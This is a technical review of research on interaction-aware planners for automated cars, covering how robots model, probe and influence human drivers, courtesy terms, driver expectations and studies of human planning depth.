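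The third manoeuvre took place at a four-way stop, where the robot would get more reward if the driver crossed first, so it reversed slightly. No one had programmed reversing as a signal, and the optimisation treats it only as a change in the distance between the two cars, though a person may well see it as courteous. Dragan explains that backing up makes it safer for the driver to go, so a driver who maximises reward goes.

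A robot can influence people even if its reward has no term for doing so. Sadigh and colleagues found that a robot would merge ahead of a driver just to reach its own goal sooner. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* adds that a robot planning in this way is more efficient than one that treats the driver as a moving obstacle.

### Tests with people at the wheel

Ten people, two women and eight men, then replaced the simulated driver. All had a driving licence and at least two years' experience. They used a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above, and they encountered robots with and without the extra terms.

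| Aim of the extra term | What people did | Test of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Driver slows down | Drove more slowly | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver moves left or right | Moved to the intended side | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver crosses first | Went first more often | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

A small p means that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance if the robot's reward had no effect. For the lane change, left and right also each differed from the control condition when tested separately (p < 0.0001 for left, p < 0.001 for right). But people did not match the simulated driver. When the robot cut in to slow them down, they slowed, though their speed did not follow the predicted curve.

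The effects are clear, though the sample of ten people is small. The large second numbers in the brackets come from measuring those people repeatedly, so they give little information about how much drivers in general vary. The participants also drove in a simulator, where nobody could get hurt.

The study gives good reason to think that a robot can use the model to pick a manoeuvre that influences people as intended. It is much weaker evidence that people plan over a short horizon or maximise reward exactly, since almost any model in which drivers avoid crashes will predict that they brake for a car cutting in. In Sadigh's account, a robot rewarded for slowing people down slowed them more than a robot without that reward. Dragan's summary instead presents the study as a win over a baseline that treats the person as an obstacle. The difference in rewards means the result does not show whether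 predicting reactions beats ignoring them when both robots have the same goal, and the evidence for that comes from simulation.

Sadigh says that a version for real roads would need a longer planning horizon, more work on safety, and a way to deal with several human drivers who also react to one another.

### Probing the driver

In the table of rewards for the quadratic example, the robot did worst when the driver responded less than it expected. The robot could have detected this while losing little reward by making a small move first. If the car moves over by 0.4 metres, the responsive driver shifts by 0.3 metres and the unresponsive one by 0.1, and the robot can then decide whether to continue.

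Sadigh built this into the planner. The robot starts with a short list of possible reward functions $\theta$ for the driver and a probability $b(\theta)$ for each. After every action, it raises the probability of those that made the driver's behaviour more likely, on the assumption that the driver is noisily rational. It then plans with an enlarged reward,

$$r_R + \lambda\,\big[H(b^t) - H(b^{t+1})\big],$$

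where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is greatest when all the possibilities are equally likely. The bracket is positive when an action leaves the robot more certain about the driver, and $\lambda$ sets how much that certainty is worth.

The list had two entries, an attentive driver and a distracted one who put less weight on avoiding collisions. With the extra term, the robot edged into the driver's lane, braked lightly in front of them, or crept forward at a junction, and observed how they reacted. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove against it, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. A comparison robot updated its probabilities in the same way but did nothing to provoke a reaction.

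On average, the two robots assigned a probability of 0.66 to "attentive" when people were paying attention and 0.34 when they were on the phone. The probing robot was more accurate in both cases. It also acted on what it learned, returning to its own lane or backing away from the junction when a distracted driver failed to react.

In the experiments, the robot also sometimes drove dangerously close to the other car, left the road, or collided, because its ordinary reward traded safety against progress. That reward is a sum, so a large enough gain in another term can outweigh the penalty for coming too close. Probing makes this worse, because the robot tests whether someone is paying attention by creating a situation that requires their attention.

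### Gains at the driver's expense

In the quadratic example, the responsive driver's reward is −0.12 when the car moves 0.4 metres and −1.92 when it moves 1.6. The larger move lowers the driver's reward by 1.80, which happens to equal the robot's gain. The nested problem does not discourage this, because the robot uses $R_H$ to predict the driver but its own reward need not include the driver's losses.

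In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) object to planners of this kind, arguing that selfishness did little harm when robots only predicted people and kept out of their way, because the robots were too timid to impose on anyone. Once a car can predict that others will give way, the same selfish objective leads it to cut people off and push forward at junctions.

Their remedy leaves the nested form alone and changes what the robot optimises. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and add a courtesy term to the robot's own cost:

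$$C_R = C_R^{\text{self}} + \lambda_c\,C_R^{\text{court}}, \qquad C_R^{\text{court}} = \max\big\{0,\; C_H(x, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H) - C_H^{\text{alt}}\big\}.$$

$C_H$ is the driver's cost under the robot's plan, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost the driver could have had in an alternative world. The weight $\lambda_c$ sets how much the robot gives up to spare the driver inconvenience. Sun and colleagues subtract the alternative so that the robot is penalised only for inconvenience it causes. The maximum with zero means that the robot gets no reward for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative. They take this asymmetry from prospect theory, a psychological account in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

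Take the alternative in the quadratic example to be an empty road, where the driver's cost is zero. The courtesy term is then $0.75\,u_R^2$, and the robot's best move becomes

$$u_R = \frac{2}{1.25 + 0.75\,\lambda_c}.$$

The car moves 1.6 metres with $\lambda_c = 0$, 1.0 metre with $\lambda_c = 1$, and 0.4 metres with $\lambda_c = 5$. At $\lambda_c = 5$ it moves as little as the robot that predicted no reaction, even though the car still predicts the driver's reaction correctly.

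Sun and colleagues tested the courtesy term in a simulated world at one-tenth scale, with a planning horizon of 10 steps of 0.1 seconds each. A selfish car, which planned without the term, merged so close in front of a human driver travelling at 0.85 metres per second that the human had to brake. As the courtesy weight $\lambda_c$ rose, the car left a larger gap, until the human could maintain speed. When both cars started at 0.9 metres per second, the selfish car accelerated and cut in, while the courteous one slowed down and merged behind. At a junction, the courteous car waited in the middle and turned left only after the oncoming human had passed.

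The outcome can depend heavily on the choice of alternative. In one test, a human wants to turn right while the robot approaches from the left. If the alternative is a world without the robot, or one in which the robot does everything it can to help, the human could have turned at once, so the robot slows down to let them. If the alternative is that the robot carries on as before, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the robot incurs no courtesy penalty by going first, and it does. The designer therefore decides who has the right of way by choosing the alternative.

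Another test put a third car behind the robot on a partly blocked road. With a high enough $\lambda_c$, the robot was courteous to the oncoming human by reversing to block the third car until the human had passed. Sun and colleagues concede that this may not be practical on a real road.

They also solved the problem differently from Sadigh, by fixing one side's plan, optimising the other's, and then swapping. In the quadratic example without courtesy, this leads to the equilibrium at 1.0 metre instead of the leader's 1.6. Their selfish cars may therefore be less pushy than the nested formula would allow.

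The courtesy term also helped to describe human driving. Sun and colleagues fitted cost functions with and without it to 100 lane changes recorded on a Californian motorway, then tested both on 53 others. The paths planned with the courtesy term were closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. Testing on separate lane changes matters because an extra term almost always improves the fit to the data used for fitting. The result does not establish why drivers left that room, however, because a generous gap also makes them less likely to be hit from behind.

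Sun and colleagues point out that the amount of courtesy measured in human drivers is not necessarily right for a robot, and they leave the choice of $\lambda_c$ open. Any mistake in the model of the driver also affects the courtesy term. If someone minds being crowded more than the robot's estimate of $C_H$ implies, the robot will underestimate the inconvenience and crowd them too much.

### What planners of 2025 and 2026 changed

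*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) still uses the nested form, with an interchangeable human model that engineers can write by hand or learn from data. The model solves for a Nash equilibrium if the two sides act at once, or solves a leader–follower game if they take turns. In the quadratic example, that choice alone makes the difference between a move of 1.0 metre and one of 1.6 metres. The framework also covers repeated encounters, because people who meet the same robot repeatedly change how they respond to it.

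*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) replaces the single best response with a sequence of best responses, for when a person and a robot steer the same system. At level 0, the person chooses a policy as if the robot contributed nothing. The level-1 robot gives its best response to that policy, the next person gives their best response to that robot, and so on for a finite number of steps. In the quadratic example, the sequence is 0 for the driver, 0.4 for the car, 0.3 for the driver and 0.64 for the car, the same as the cautious robot produced by replanning. A person at a low level reacts to an outdated idea of the robot, which the nested form of 2016 does not allow.

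*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) studies repeated lane changes and models two hidden quantities in the driver, a strategy for the present encounter that can change quickly and a belief about the robot that changes slowly. If drivers learn that the robot always backs off, they have less reason to yield, and the robot loses the influence that the nested plan relies on. BAIT therefore plans over the driver's belief as well as the next manoeuvre, and tries to preserve enough influence that drivers keep making room. This conflicts with courtesy, because giving way to a driver may teach them to hold their speed next time. The belief is hard to estimate because it affects the driver's actions only through the current strategy. A driver who brakes may have come to expect that the robot will merge regardless, or may just be in no hurry.

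## What the person is assumed to know about the robot's next moves

A driver can make room for a merging car only if they expect it to come over. Models differ in what they assume the driver predicts the robot will do, and the same driver with the same reward function responds quite differently under each assumption.

### Four assumptions about what the driver expects

In Sadigh's planner, the human driver knows every steering and pedal input that the robot car plans to make over the next $N$ steps. Sadigh first assumes that the driver makes a simple estimate of these inputs at each step, based on what the car has done so far. She then sets this estimate equal to the plan the car has computed.

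Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, also define a driver who expects the car to keep its current speed and heading, and who picks the actions that earn the most reward given that course. This driver's predicted response doesn't depend on what the car is planning, so a robot that uses this model predicts no benefit from nudging. When Sripathy and colleagues simulated a merge into a gap that was too small for the car, only the planner that assumed the driver knew its plan predicted that the driver would yield.

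A driver may also predict the car's course from what it seems to be trying to do. They attribute a reward function to the car and expect it to pursue that reward in a *noisily rational* way, so they assign probabilities to several possible courses instead of forecasting one. As Dragan points out, drivers can't look up a robot's reward function, so they may attribute the wrong one. For example, they may think a car that is trying to move into their lane is only steering around a pothole.

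The best-informed driver knows the car's *policy*, including how it would react if they braked, held their speed or closed the gap.

The quadratic merging example shows how much depends on the choice. The rewards were

$$R_H = -u_H^2 - 3(u_R - u_H)^2, \qquad R_R = -(u_R - 2)^2 - 4(u_R - u_H)^2,$$

where the car moves over by $u_R$ metres and the driver shifts by $u_H$ to make room. A driver who is unsure about $u_R$ does best to shift by three-quarters of the average move they expect. Suppose the robot assumes that the driver knows its plan. It then moves over by 1.6 metres, whatever the driver really expects.

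| What the driver expects | Driver shifts | Robot's reward | Driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual plan:** the car moves over 1.6 m | 1.2 m | −0.80 | −1.92 |
| **Present velocity:** the car goes straight on | 0 m | −10.40 | −7.68 |
| **Noisily rational:** 1.6 m or straight on, equally likely | 0.6 m | −4.16 | −3.36 |
| **Policy:** the car settles for less if the driver holds firm | 0.21 m | −7.84 | −5.81 |

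The robot's plan, its reward function and the driver's reward function are the same in every row. (The 0.21 metres in the last row comes from a calculation further on.)

The cautious move of 0.4 metres gives the robot a reward of −2.60 if the driver knows it is coming and −3.20 if they expect the car to go straight on. The bold move's reward is 1.80 higher than the cautious move's if the driver knows the plan and 7.20 lower if they expect the car to go straight on. If every driver is one or the other, the bold move is better on average only when more than 80 per cent of them know the plan.

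The example exaggerates the loss in one respect, because the driver can't revise their first choice. A real driver would see the car coming over and shift late, so the robot's reward would probably fall between −10.40 and −0.80, depending on how quickly the driver reacted.

### How far ahead a car's course can be guessed

Sadigh argues that drivers can extrapolate the car's course over a short horizon, but how accurately they can do so depends on the horizon's length. Suppose a car that has been driving straight begins to accelerate sideways at 1 metre per second squared. A driver who extrapolates from its velocity at the start misjudges its sideways position by $\tfrac{1}{2}t^2$ metres after $t$ seconds, which is about 12 centimetres after half a second, 50 centimetres after one second and 2 metres after two. Knowing the car's plan instead of extrapolating therefore makes little difference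 over half a second but a great deal over two. Fisac and colleagues call exact knowledge of the car's path "hardly realistic" for anything but very short horizons.

Drivers can plan further ahead than they can foresee a robot's motion. A driver can plan to take an exit half a minute away while having only a vague idea of where the next car will be in three seconds. An engineer who assumes that the driver knows the robot's plan should therefore keep $N$ small, but this limit on the model doesn't show how far ahead drivers add up reward.

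Even with a short horizon, the assumption fails at the start of a manoeuvre. Before the car begins to move over, its sideways velocity is zero, so an extrapolating driver expects no sideways movement. Once the car is crossing at a steady 0.8 metres per second, the driver extrapolates correctly. When it straightens up, the driver briefly expects it to keep coming. The prediction is therefore poor at the start, when the robot has to decide whether to merge. An indicator light helps because it lets the driver know that a lane change is coming, though not exactly when or how fast.

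Fisac and colleagues tested a planner that relies on this knowledge for longer. They put their simulated car with the two-second horizon behind a driver who held a steady 24 metres per second and never reacted. At every step, the planner predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second to get out of the way. The driver didn't, and the car had to brake abruptly. Replanning kept the car from hitting the driver but didn't correct the prediction, because the model of the driver stayed the same.

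Fisac and colleagues also tested the gradient term that runs through the driver's reaction, which they had left out of their main experiments. With the term included, a car that started behind the driver in the next lane tried to merge before it had finished overtaking, and the two collided. They attribute the collision to the assumption that the driver adapts to the car's path in advance. They recommend leaving the term out in scenarios like theirs, where it took a lot of computation and otherwise made no difference. But their simulated driver accurately predicted the car's next half-second, so a failure to see the car coming can't fully explain the collision. The planner's local search may also have contributed.

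*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports an experiment with real drivers. Twenty people, in ten pairs, drove merges in a virtual-reality simulator with a speed limit of 80 kilometres per hour. The researchers told them that another participant would always be driving the other car, but in half of the trials Sadigh's planner was controlling it, with a different model of vehicle motion and newly tuned reward weights.

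The outcomes looked fairly normal. There were 11 collisions in 400 trials with the automated car and 3 in 400 between people, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people spent longer looking at the automated car, and they felt safe less often by the end of the merge. Thirteen of the twenty noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. One said a green car, which was automated, "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another complained of "abrupt speed changes".

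These drivers evidently did not feel that they knew the car's plan. The study is weaker evidence about how well they could predict the next half-second, because an impression of a whole merge doesn't measure that. The abrupt speed changes may also have come from the retuned weights. The simulator had no mirrors, so people had to turn their heads to check on the other car, though this was equally true when a person was driving that car.

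### Replanning undermines a known plan

A receding-horizon planner assumes the driver knows all $N$ steps of its plan but carries out only the first, so the driver may have prepared for moves that never happen. The plan usually changes in response to something unexpected, but the robot can have a reason to abandon it even when the driver acts exactly as predicted.

Suppose the driver in the quadratic example expects a move of 1.6 metres and has already shifted by 1.2. Another vehicle then draws level on the far side, so the driver can't move back. If the robot replans now, it maximises

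$$-(u_R - 2)^2 - 4(u_R - 1.2)^2,$$

and the best move is 1.36 metres, which earns −0.51 instead of −0.80. Planning to move 1.6 metres was worthwhile because it made the driver shift further. Once the driver has shifted, the last 24 centimetres bring the robot uncomfortably close for little gain.

A driver who understood this would not have expected the robot to move 1.6 metres. They would have expected 1.36 and shifted by 1.02, the robot would then have chosen about 1.22, and so on down to the equilibrium, where the robot moves 1.0 metre and the driver 0.75. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The robot gets the leader's advantage only if the driver believes it is committed to its plan, and a planner that starts afresh at every step has made no commitment. If the driver remains free to adjust, the problem doesn't arise in this example, because the robot repeats the same calculation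 and gets 1.6 again.

### Motions whose beginnings reveal the rest

Someone who wants to keep the actual-plan assumption can reply that the robot should make its plan easier to guess. Fisac, Liu and colleagues, in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, worked out how. They call a plan *t-predictable* if a person who knows the robot's goal and has seen its first $t$ actions can infer the remaining ones. The score of a plan $a_1, \dots, a_T$, from starting state $S$ with goal $G$, is

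$$P_t(a) = P(a_{t+1}, \dots, a_T \mid S, G, a_1, \dots, a_t).$$

The probability is the observer's, and the observer expects a noisily rational robot. If $c$ is the cost of finishing the task in a particular way, then

$$P_t(a) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, c(a_{t+1:T})}}{\sum_{\tilde{a}} e^{-\beta\, c(\tilde{a}_{t+1:T})}},$$

where the sum runs over every way of finishing from the state reached after $t$ actions. The score is high when one way of finishing is much cheaper than the others. The robot can't change how people reason, but it can choose a first action that leaves only one sensible continuation.

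Suppose a robot has to visit several places. Going to the nearest one first takes 2 units of travel and leaves two possible routes for the rest, of 8 and 8.1 units. With $\beta = 1$, an observer gives the shorter route a probability of only 52 per cent. A different first stop takes 3 units and leaves routes of 8 and 11, so the observer gives the shorter one 95 per cent. Starting there adds one unit to the robot's total travel but makes the rest of its route much easier to predict.

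Fisac, Liu and colleagues tested the idea online with 242 people and analysed the 200 who passed their attention checks. Each person watched three robots collect five or six targets. One robot took the shortest route, one planned to be predictable after its first target, and one after its second. Depending on their group, people saw zero, one or two targets collected before guessing the order of the rest. They made the smallest errors with the robot designed for the number of targets they had seen, although after two targets the difference from the robot designed for one was not statistically significant. Across layouts, the predicted probability of a correct guess correlated with people's success at $r = 0.87$.

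That correlation also supports the idea that people expect robots to be roughly rational, at least when they know the goal and have time to think. But the researchers chose layouts where the three robots took different routes and predictability could improve most, so the improvement would be smaller in an average layout.

People didn't always prefer the most predictable robot. Those who had seen two targets rated the robot designed for one at least as highly as the robot designed for two, because they found the two-target robot's opening moves wasteful. One participant complained that it "mostly starts out in the worst way".

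In a second study, 14 people worked with a real robot that drove to five power sources in turn. The person had to jam a sensor at the third, fourth and fifth sources by steering a small ball-shaped robot to each one before the first robot arrived. A wrong guess about the order could ruin the trial. Each person did four trials with a robot that took the shortest route and four with one that was predictable after its first stop. People succeeded more often with the predictable robot (χ²(1) = 11.17, p < 0.001), and 12 of the 14 preferred it.

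The equivalent for a car would be an early movement that makes sense only as the start of a merge. Fisac, Liu and colleagues sketch how their method extends to continuous motion, but they did not test this version on people. In their sketch, a robot choosing between two passages would take the narrower one because it leaves less doubt about the robot's path. For their tasks, they also assume that the observer knows the goal, but a driver on a main road may not know whether the car beside them is trying to merge at all.

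The reply therefore deals with part of the objection. The driver can infer what comes next from a well-chosen first move, but only after seeing it. The robot also has to carry on as that move suggested, which limits how freely it can replan. Fisac, Liu and colleagues' robots did this, visiting the targets in the order they had chosen at the start.

### Plans, policies and pushing back

In the nested problem, the driver takes the car's plan $\mathbf{u}_R$ as fixed and compares different values of $u_H$, so they never see a benefit in holding their speed to make the car back off. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), whose hierarchical planner used a five-second game, object that this merely reverses the error of planners that treat people as moving obstacles, because the person now treats the robot's path as unalterable.

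Their game uses policies instead. At each half-second step, the driver sees where both cars are and what the robot car is doing, then responds with some noise. Neither side knows the other's later actions in advance, but each knows how the other would choose in every situation, so the driver can take into account how their own action will change the robot car's next one. The computer solves the game backwards from the final step, using the values of later states to work out the best action at each earlier step.

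This allows the car to behave in ways that no fixed plan can describe. In one simulation, the faster robot car came up close behind the driver, because the game predicted that the driver would then have a reason to change lanes and let it pass. The car overtook in its own lane if the driver moved over, and changed lanes itself if they didn't. Fisac and colleagues stress that this behaviour, which may not be good driving, depends on the reward the designer chooses. Whether the car overtook also depended on its confidence in the model. It overtook with $\beta = 1$ but stayed behind when $\beta$ was below 0.3, since a less predictable driver was more likely to do something that caused a crash.

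Knowledge of the policy gives the driver power over the car, as the quadratic example shows. Suppose the driver knows that the car always settles for its best response to wherever they are. For a given $u_H$, that best response is

$$u_R = 0.4 + 0.8\,u_H.$$

Every metre the driver gives up brings the car 80 centimetres further over. The driver puts this into their own reward,

$$-u_H^2 - 3(0.4 - 0.2\,u_H)^2,$$

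and finds that it is highest at $u_H \approx 0.21$. The car then moves over by only 0.57 metres. The driver's reward is −0.43, compared with −1.92 when they took the plan of 1.6 metres as given, and the robot's falls from −0.80 to −2.55. The driver has become the leader.

The last row of the earlier table shows what happens if this driver is wrong about the car. The driver shifts by 0.21 metres and expects the car to stop at 0.57 metres, but it comes over by 1.6 metres, and both do badly. A robot that relies on being the leader is therefore at risk from drivers who have learned that robots usually follow.

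Sadigh accepts that her model would not work well in adversarial situations but defends it as useful for everyday driving. Whether everyday drivers try to make a robot give way depends partly on how well they can anticipate its reactions.

### How many levels of reasoning people manage

To predict how a car will react, a driver may have to consider what the car predicts the driver will do, which depends in turn on what the car predicts the driver expects of it. *Game Theory of Mind* (2008) describes the general problem as an infinite regress, in which each player infers the values of someone who is inferring theirs. People must stop somewhere, and psychologists use small matrix games to study where.

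*Learning in Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) uses 75 such games and sorts them by the number of reasoning steps they require. In a one-step game, the player has an option that is best whatever the opponent does. In a two-step game, the opponent has such an option instead, so the player has to spot it and respond. In a three-step game, the player has an option that would never be sensible to take. The opponent can rule it out and use that to determine their own best choice, and the player responds to that choice.

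A driver who assumes the car will keep its current velocity needs no steps of reasoning about how the car chooses its actions. A driver who works out the car's plan from the reward they think it is maximising needs roughly two. A driver who works out the car's policy needs at least three, because they have to predict how the car will respond to what it observes or predicts them doing.

Hedden and Zhang's experiments (2002), which Dragan cites against equilibrium models, found that people tended to start by assuming that their opponent did not look ahead, and revised this assumption only gradually. Later work gives little reason to assume that people reason further than this. Grehl and Tutić's *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games* (2015) gave a more pessimistic estimate of people's skill at repeated reasoning than earlier studies. It also examined whether people stop early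 because they can't go further or because they doubt that the other players are rational. In one test, the dirty faces game, each player sees everyone's face but their own and has to infer its state from what the others do. Beliefs about the others' rationality explained none of the limits in that game, which suggests that the players' own reasoning ability was the constraint.

People may also reason in an order that doesn't suit these games. In *What Eye Movements Can Tell about Theory of Mind in a Strategic Game*, Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues (2012) argue that players prefer to think forwards from the first decision, as they would about cause and effect, even though only working backwards reliably finds the best choice. A computer solving the five-second driving game works backwards.

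These results count against the idea that drivers calculate a robot's policy from scratch, but they don't show that drivers are ignorant of it. The games are unfamiliar puzzles, whereas someone who shares a road with automated cars every day can notice that they brake whenever another car cuts in, and act on that without knowing why the cars brake.

### Do drivers exploit cautious cars?

If a car always gives way, pushing in front of it carries no risk. In the merging game from the first section, a driver who is certain that the car will wait keeps their speed and gets a reward of 2 instead of 1. Millard-Ball made this argument about pedestrians and automated vehicles in 2018. A 2022 field experiment by Soni and colleagues found that drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when interacting with an automated vehicle.

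*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) summarises both of those works and looks for the same effect in ordinary traffic. It uses 25,906 recordings, each about nine seconds long, from Waymo's self-driving cars. A program searched these for moments when a human driver changed lanes in front of another vehicle, and found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of human drivers nearby.

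| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| **Median gap** | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| **Median gap at similar speeds** | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| **Gaps under 10 m** | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| **Gaps under 5 m** | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers left about 2 metres less in front of the Waymo car, and the difference remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 kilometres per hour. The difference is small compared with how much gaps vary in general. The shortest gaps were also less common in front of the Waymo car, which one would not expect if drivers were pushing in as aggressively as they could.

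Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car they know won't contest the gap, or they may have come to see a short gap as safer because the car brakes reliably. Recordings of where cars went can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference may not matter much for a robot's predictions, since in both cases drivers have learned something about its policy and respond to that.

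The evidence for exploitation is weaker than the researchers suggest, however. Cars cutting in front of the Waymo car were typically 6.9 kilometres per hour faster than it, compared with 3.8 for those cutting in front of human drivers, and the researchers take this as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo car to accommodate them. But a car that is faster than the one behind it is pulling away, which makes a short gap less dangerous. The gap was not closing in 91.4 per cent of the Waymo cases. The researchers also acknowledge that the Waymo car keeps a larger distance from the vehicle ahead, which may create openings that human drivers don't leave.

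Drivers differ in how they respond to a car that seems pushy. Of the 13 people in Scarì and colleagues' study who noticed a difference between the cars, seven became more cautious around them and five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead. They believed they were dealing with another person, so they were reacting to how the car drove, not to any reputation automated cars have.

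Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least 2 metres of extra buffer when another vehicle may cut in. That would make a cut-in safer but could also make the next one more tempting. They also raise the possibility of varying the car's behaviour a little so that drivers can't rely on it to yield. This would make the car harder to exploit but also harder to predict, and drivers won't make room for a merge they can't predict.

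## How far ahead people plan

Assuming a short horizon reduces the computation a robot has to do, so engineers have a reason to assume one whether or not people actually plan that way. Psychologists have mostly used games and puzzles to measure how far ahead people plan. Researchers who study walking and steering have also measured planning horizons in seconds.

### Estimating depth from choices

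Researchers can't observe a person's planning directly, so they infer its depth from choices. They write a program that searches a set number of steps ahead, run it at several depths, and see which depth makes the person's choices most probable.

The noisily rational driver behind the slow truck pulls out 27 per cent of the time with a horizon of five steps and 73 per cent of the time with seven. Suppose a driver meets ten such trucks and pulls out three times. The probability of that record is proportional to 0.27³ × 0.73⁷ if $N = 5$, and to 0.73³ × 0.27⁷ if $N = 7$. The first is more than 50 times the second, so five is much the better estimate. But the comparison assumes that the driver's rewards are known. A driver with a seven-step horizon and a penalty of 5 points for pulling out, instead of 3, would be just as likely to produce this record as the five-step driver. Laboratory tasks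 reduce this problem by telling people what wins the game or what reward each move earns.

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) gives the most thorough estimate of how far ahead people plan. It uses a larger version of noughts and crosses, played on a board of 4 by 9 squares, in which the first player to line up four pieces wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, far too many for anyone to search to the end. The study models a player as a program that scores each position by counting patterns of pieces. The program builds a tree of possible continuations by repeatedly extending the line of play that looks best for both sides and dropping moves with poor scores. To reproduce human mistakes, it adds noise to the scores and leaves out some patterns at random.

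Planning depth is the length of the best line in the finished tree. It counts both players' moves, so a depth of five means three of one's own moves and two replies. Forty people played each other without a time limit. The program was fitted to part of each person's play and predicted 40.8 per cent of their remaining moves exactly. The best fits had depths of 4 to 6. In a separate experiment with an eye tracker, ten players tended to look at the squares the program visited in its search, which suggests they were considering similar lines of play.

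The figure of 4 to 6 is probably too high as a measure of careful thought, and it exceeds what the players reported. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that the noise in the scores adds up along each line, so the program's plans are firm for the first few moves and loose for later ones. The program also stops searching at random times, and often continues after its choice has settled. When they made it stop once further search was unlikely to change the move, the estimated depth fell. The comparisons between groups of players are more trustworthy than the figure itself, because the effect of expertise held up under a range of stopping rules.

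### Practised players and beginners

Thirty people played against a computer in five sessions, and their estimated planning depth rose by about one move from the first to the last. They also played faster, so the extra depth didn't come from taking longer over each move. The players gained 90 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, and van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Depth also rose among 1,000 users of a phone version, by a little under one move over their first hundred games.

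Another thirty people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned further ahead when they had more time, but only by about 0.6 of a move between the 5-second and 20-second limits. They didn't play any better with more time, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

People may barely look ahead when a game is new to them. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play unfamiliar board games against each other, one round of each. They compared the 9,892 moves with the choices of two programs. One looked a single move ahead and judged the resulting position by general rules that anyone could work out from the instructions. The other searched about five moves deep and scored positions in a more refined way, much like the program for four-in-a-row. On average, the one-move program assigned about 1.7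 times as much probability to the move the person played as the deeper program did. It also had the largest weight in the best-fitting mixture of programs for 37 of the 41 games. The exceptions included noughts and crosses, which most people already know. Towards the end of a game, when there are fewer moves to choose from, programs that searched deeper fitted about as well.

The two programs differ in how they score positions as well as in search depth, so part of the gap may reflect what beginners notice rather than how far ahead they search. Van Opheusden and colleagues' players were also fairly new to their game in the first session, yet their estimated depth was already about five. A difference that large is hard to explain by a few rounds of practice, so some of it must come from the models.

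A player who looks only one move ahead can still spend several turns building towards a win without picturing the winning move. This is because the one-move program rates a position by how far it advances the player towards a complete line and how far it blocks the opponent. When Collins and colleagues removed either progress or blocking from the score, the program fitted people's moves less well.

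### Unpleasant steps cut the search short

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, found that people don't look equally far along every course of action, as they would if a single number $N$ described their planning. Participants moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys, and each move won or lost a known amount. On each trial they had to plan a sequence of 2 to 8 moves for the highest total. A few moves carried a large loss (70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the group) but could lead to a gain of 140.

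People tended to stop considering a sequence as soon as it reached the large loss. This was harmless in the group that lost 140, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. People in the other groups did it even though it lost them points. They could accept the loss in short sequences, where there was little else to work out, but they avoided the same moves when they came at the end of a longer one.

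Huys and colleagues compared several models to check whether people were simply short-sighted in general. A model in which people examine every sequence to the end predicted 77 per cent of choices. Adding a fixed chance of stopping at each step improved the fit, and allowing a separate, higher chance of stopping after a large loss improved it again. The best model also included an attraction to boxes that had usually been rewarding, and predicted 91 per cent. That attraction could mislead people. With one move left from one particular box, people moved to a box that lost them 20 points about 40 per cent of the time, when the alternative gained 20. The losing box usually led to a large reward, but no moves remained to collect it.

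To a robot, this kind of pruning looks like a short horizon until the circumstances change. Suppose a driver behind the slow truck can add up rewards over eight steps but stops evaluating any plan that starts as badly as pulling out does, so only the −3 counts. This driver stays behind the truck, as does a driver with $N = 5$. If the truck then slows down so that each step behind it has a reward of −0.3, the driver with $N = 5$ changes lanes, because pulling out totals −1 and staying totals −1.5. The pruning driver compares −3 for pulling out with −2.4 for staying, and still stays. A robot that had estimated $N = 5$ from the earlier behaviour would wrongly expect the pruning driver to pull out.

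### Habits that stand in for the later future

People who stop searching early need some way to judge the point they have reached. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) proposed that people use values learned from past rewards as the terminal value. The researchers call this strategy "plan-until-habit".

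The task had three stages. People first chose between two pictures, each of which led to its own middle state 70 per cent of the time and to the other picture's middle state the rest of the time. A second choice led in the same way to one of four end states, only one of which held a point. The point stayed in place for about five trials and then moved. A person's choices after winning a point show how far ahead they had planned.

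| Transitions on the trial that won | Plans both stages | Plans one stage, then habit | Habit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual, then usual** | repeats first choice | repeats | repeats |
| **Usual, then rare** | switches | repeats | repeats |
| **Rare, then usual** | switches | switches | repeats |
| **Rare, then rare** | repeats | switches | repeats |

After winning a point in a two-stage task, someone who plans both stages aims for the end state where they won it and makes the first choice most likely to lead there. Someone who plans only one stage aims for the middle state they passed through, which now has a higher learned value, and ignores whether the second transition was unlikely. Someone acting on habit alone repeats whatever they did before the win.

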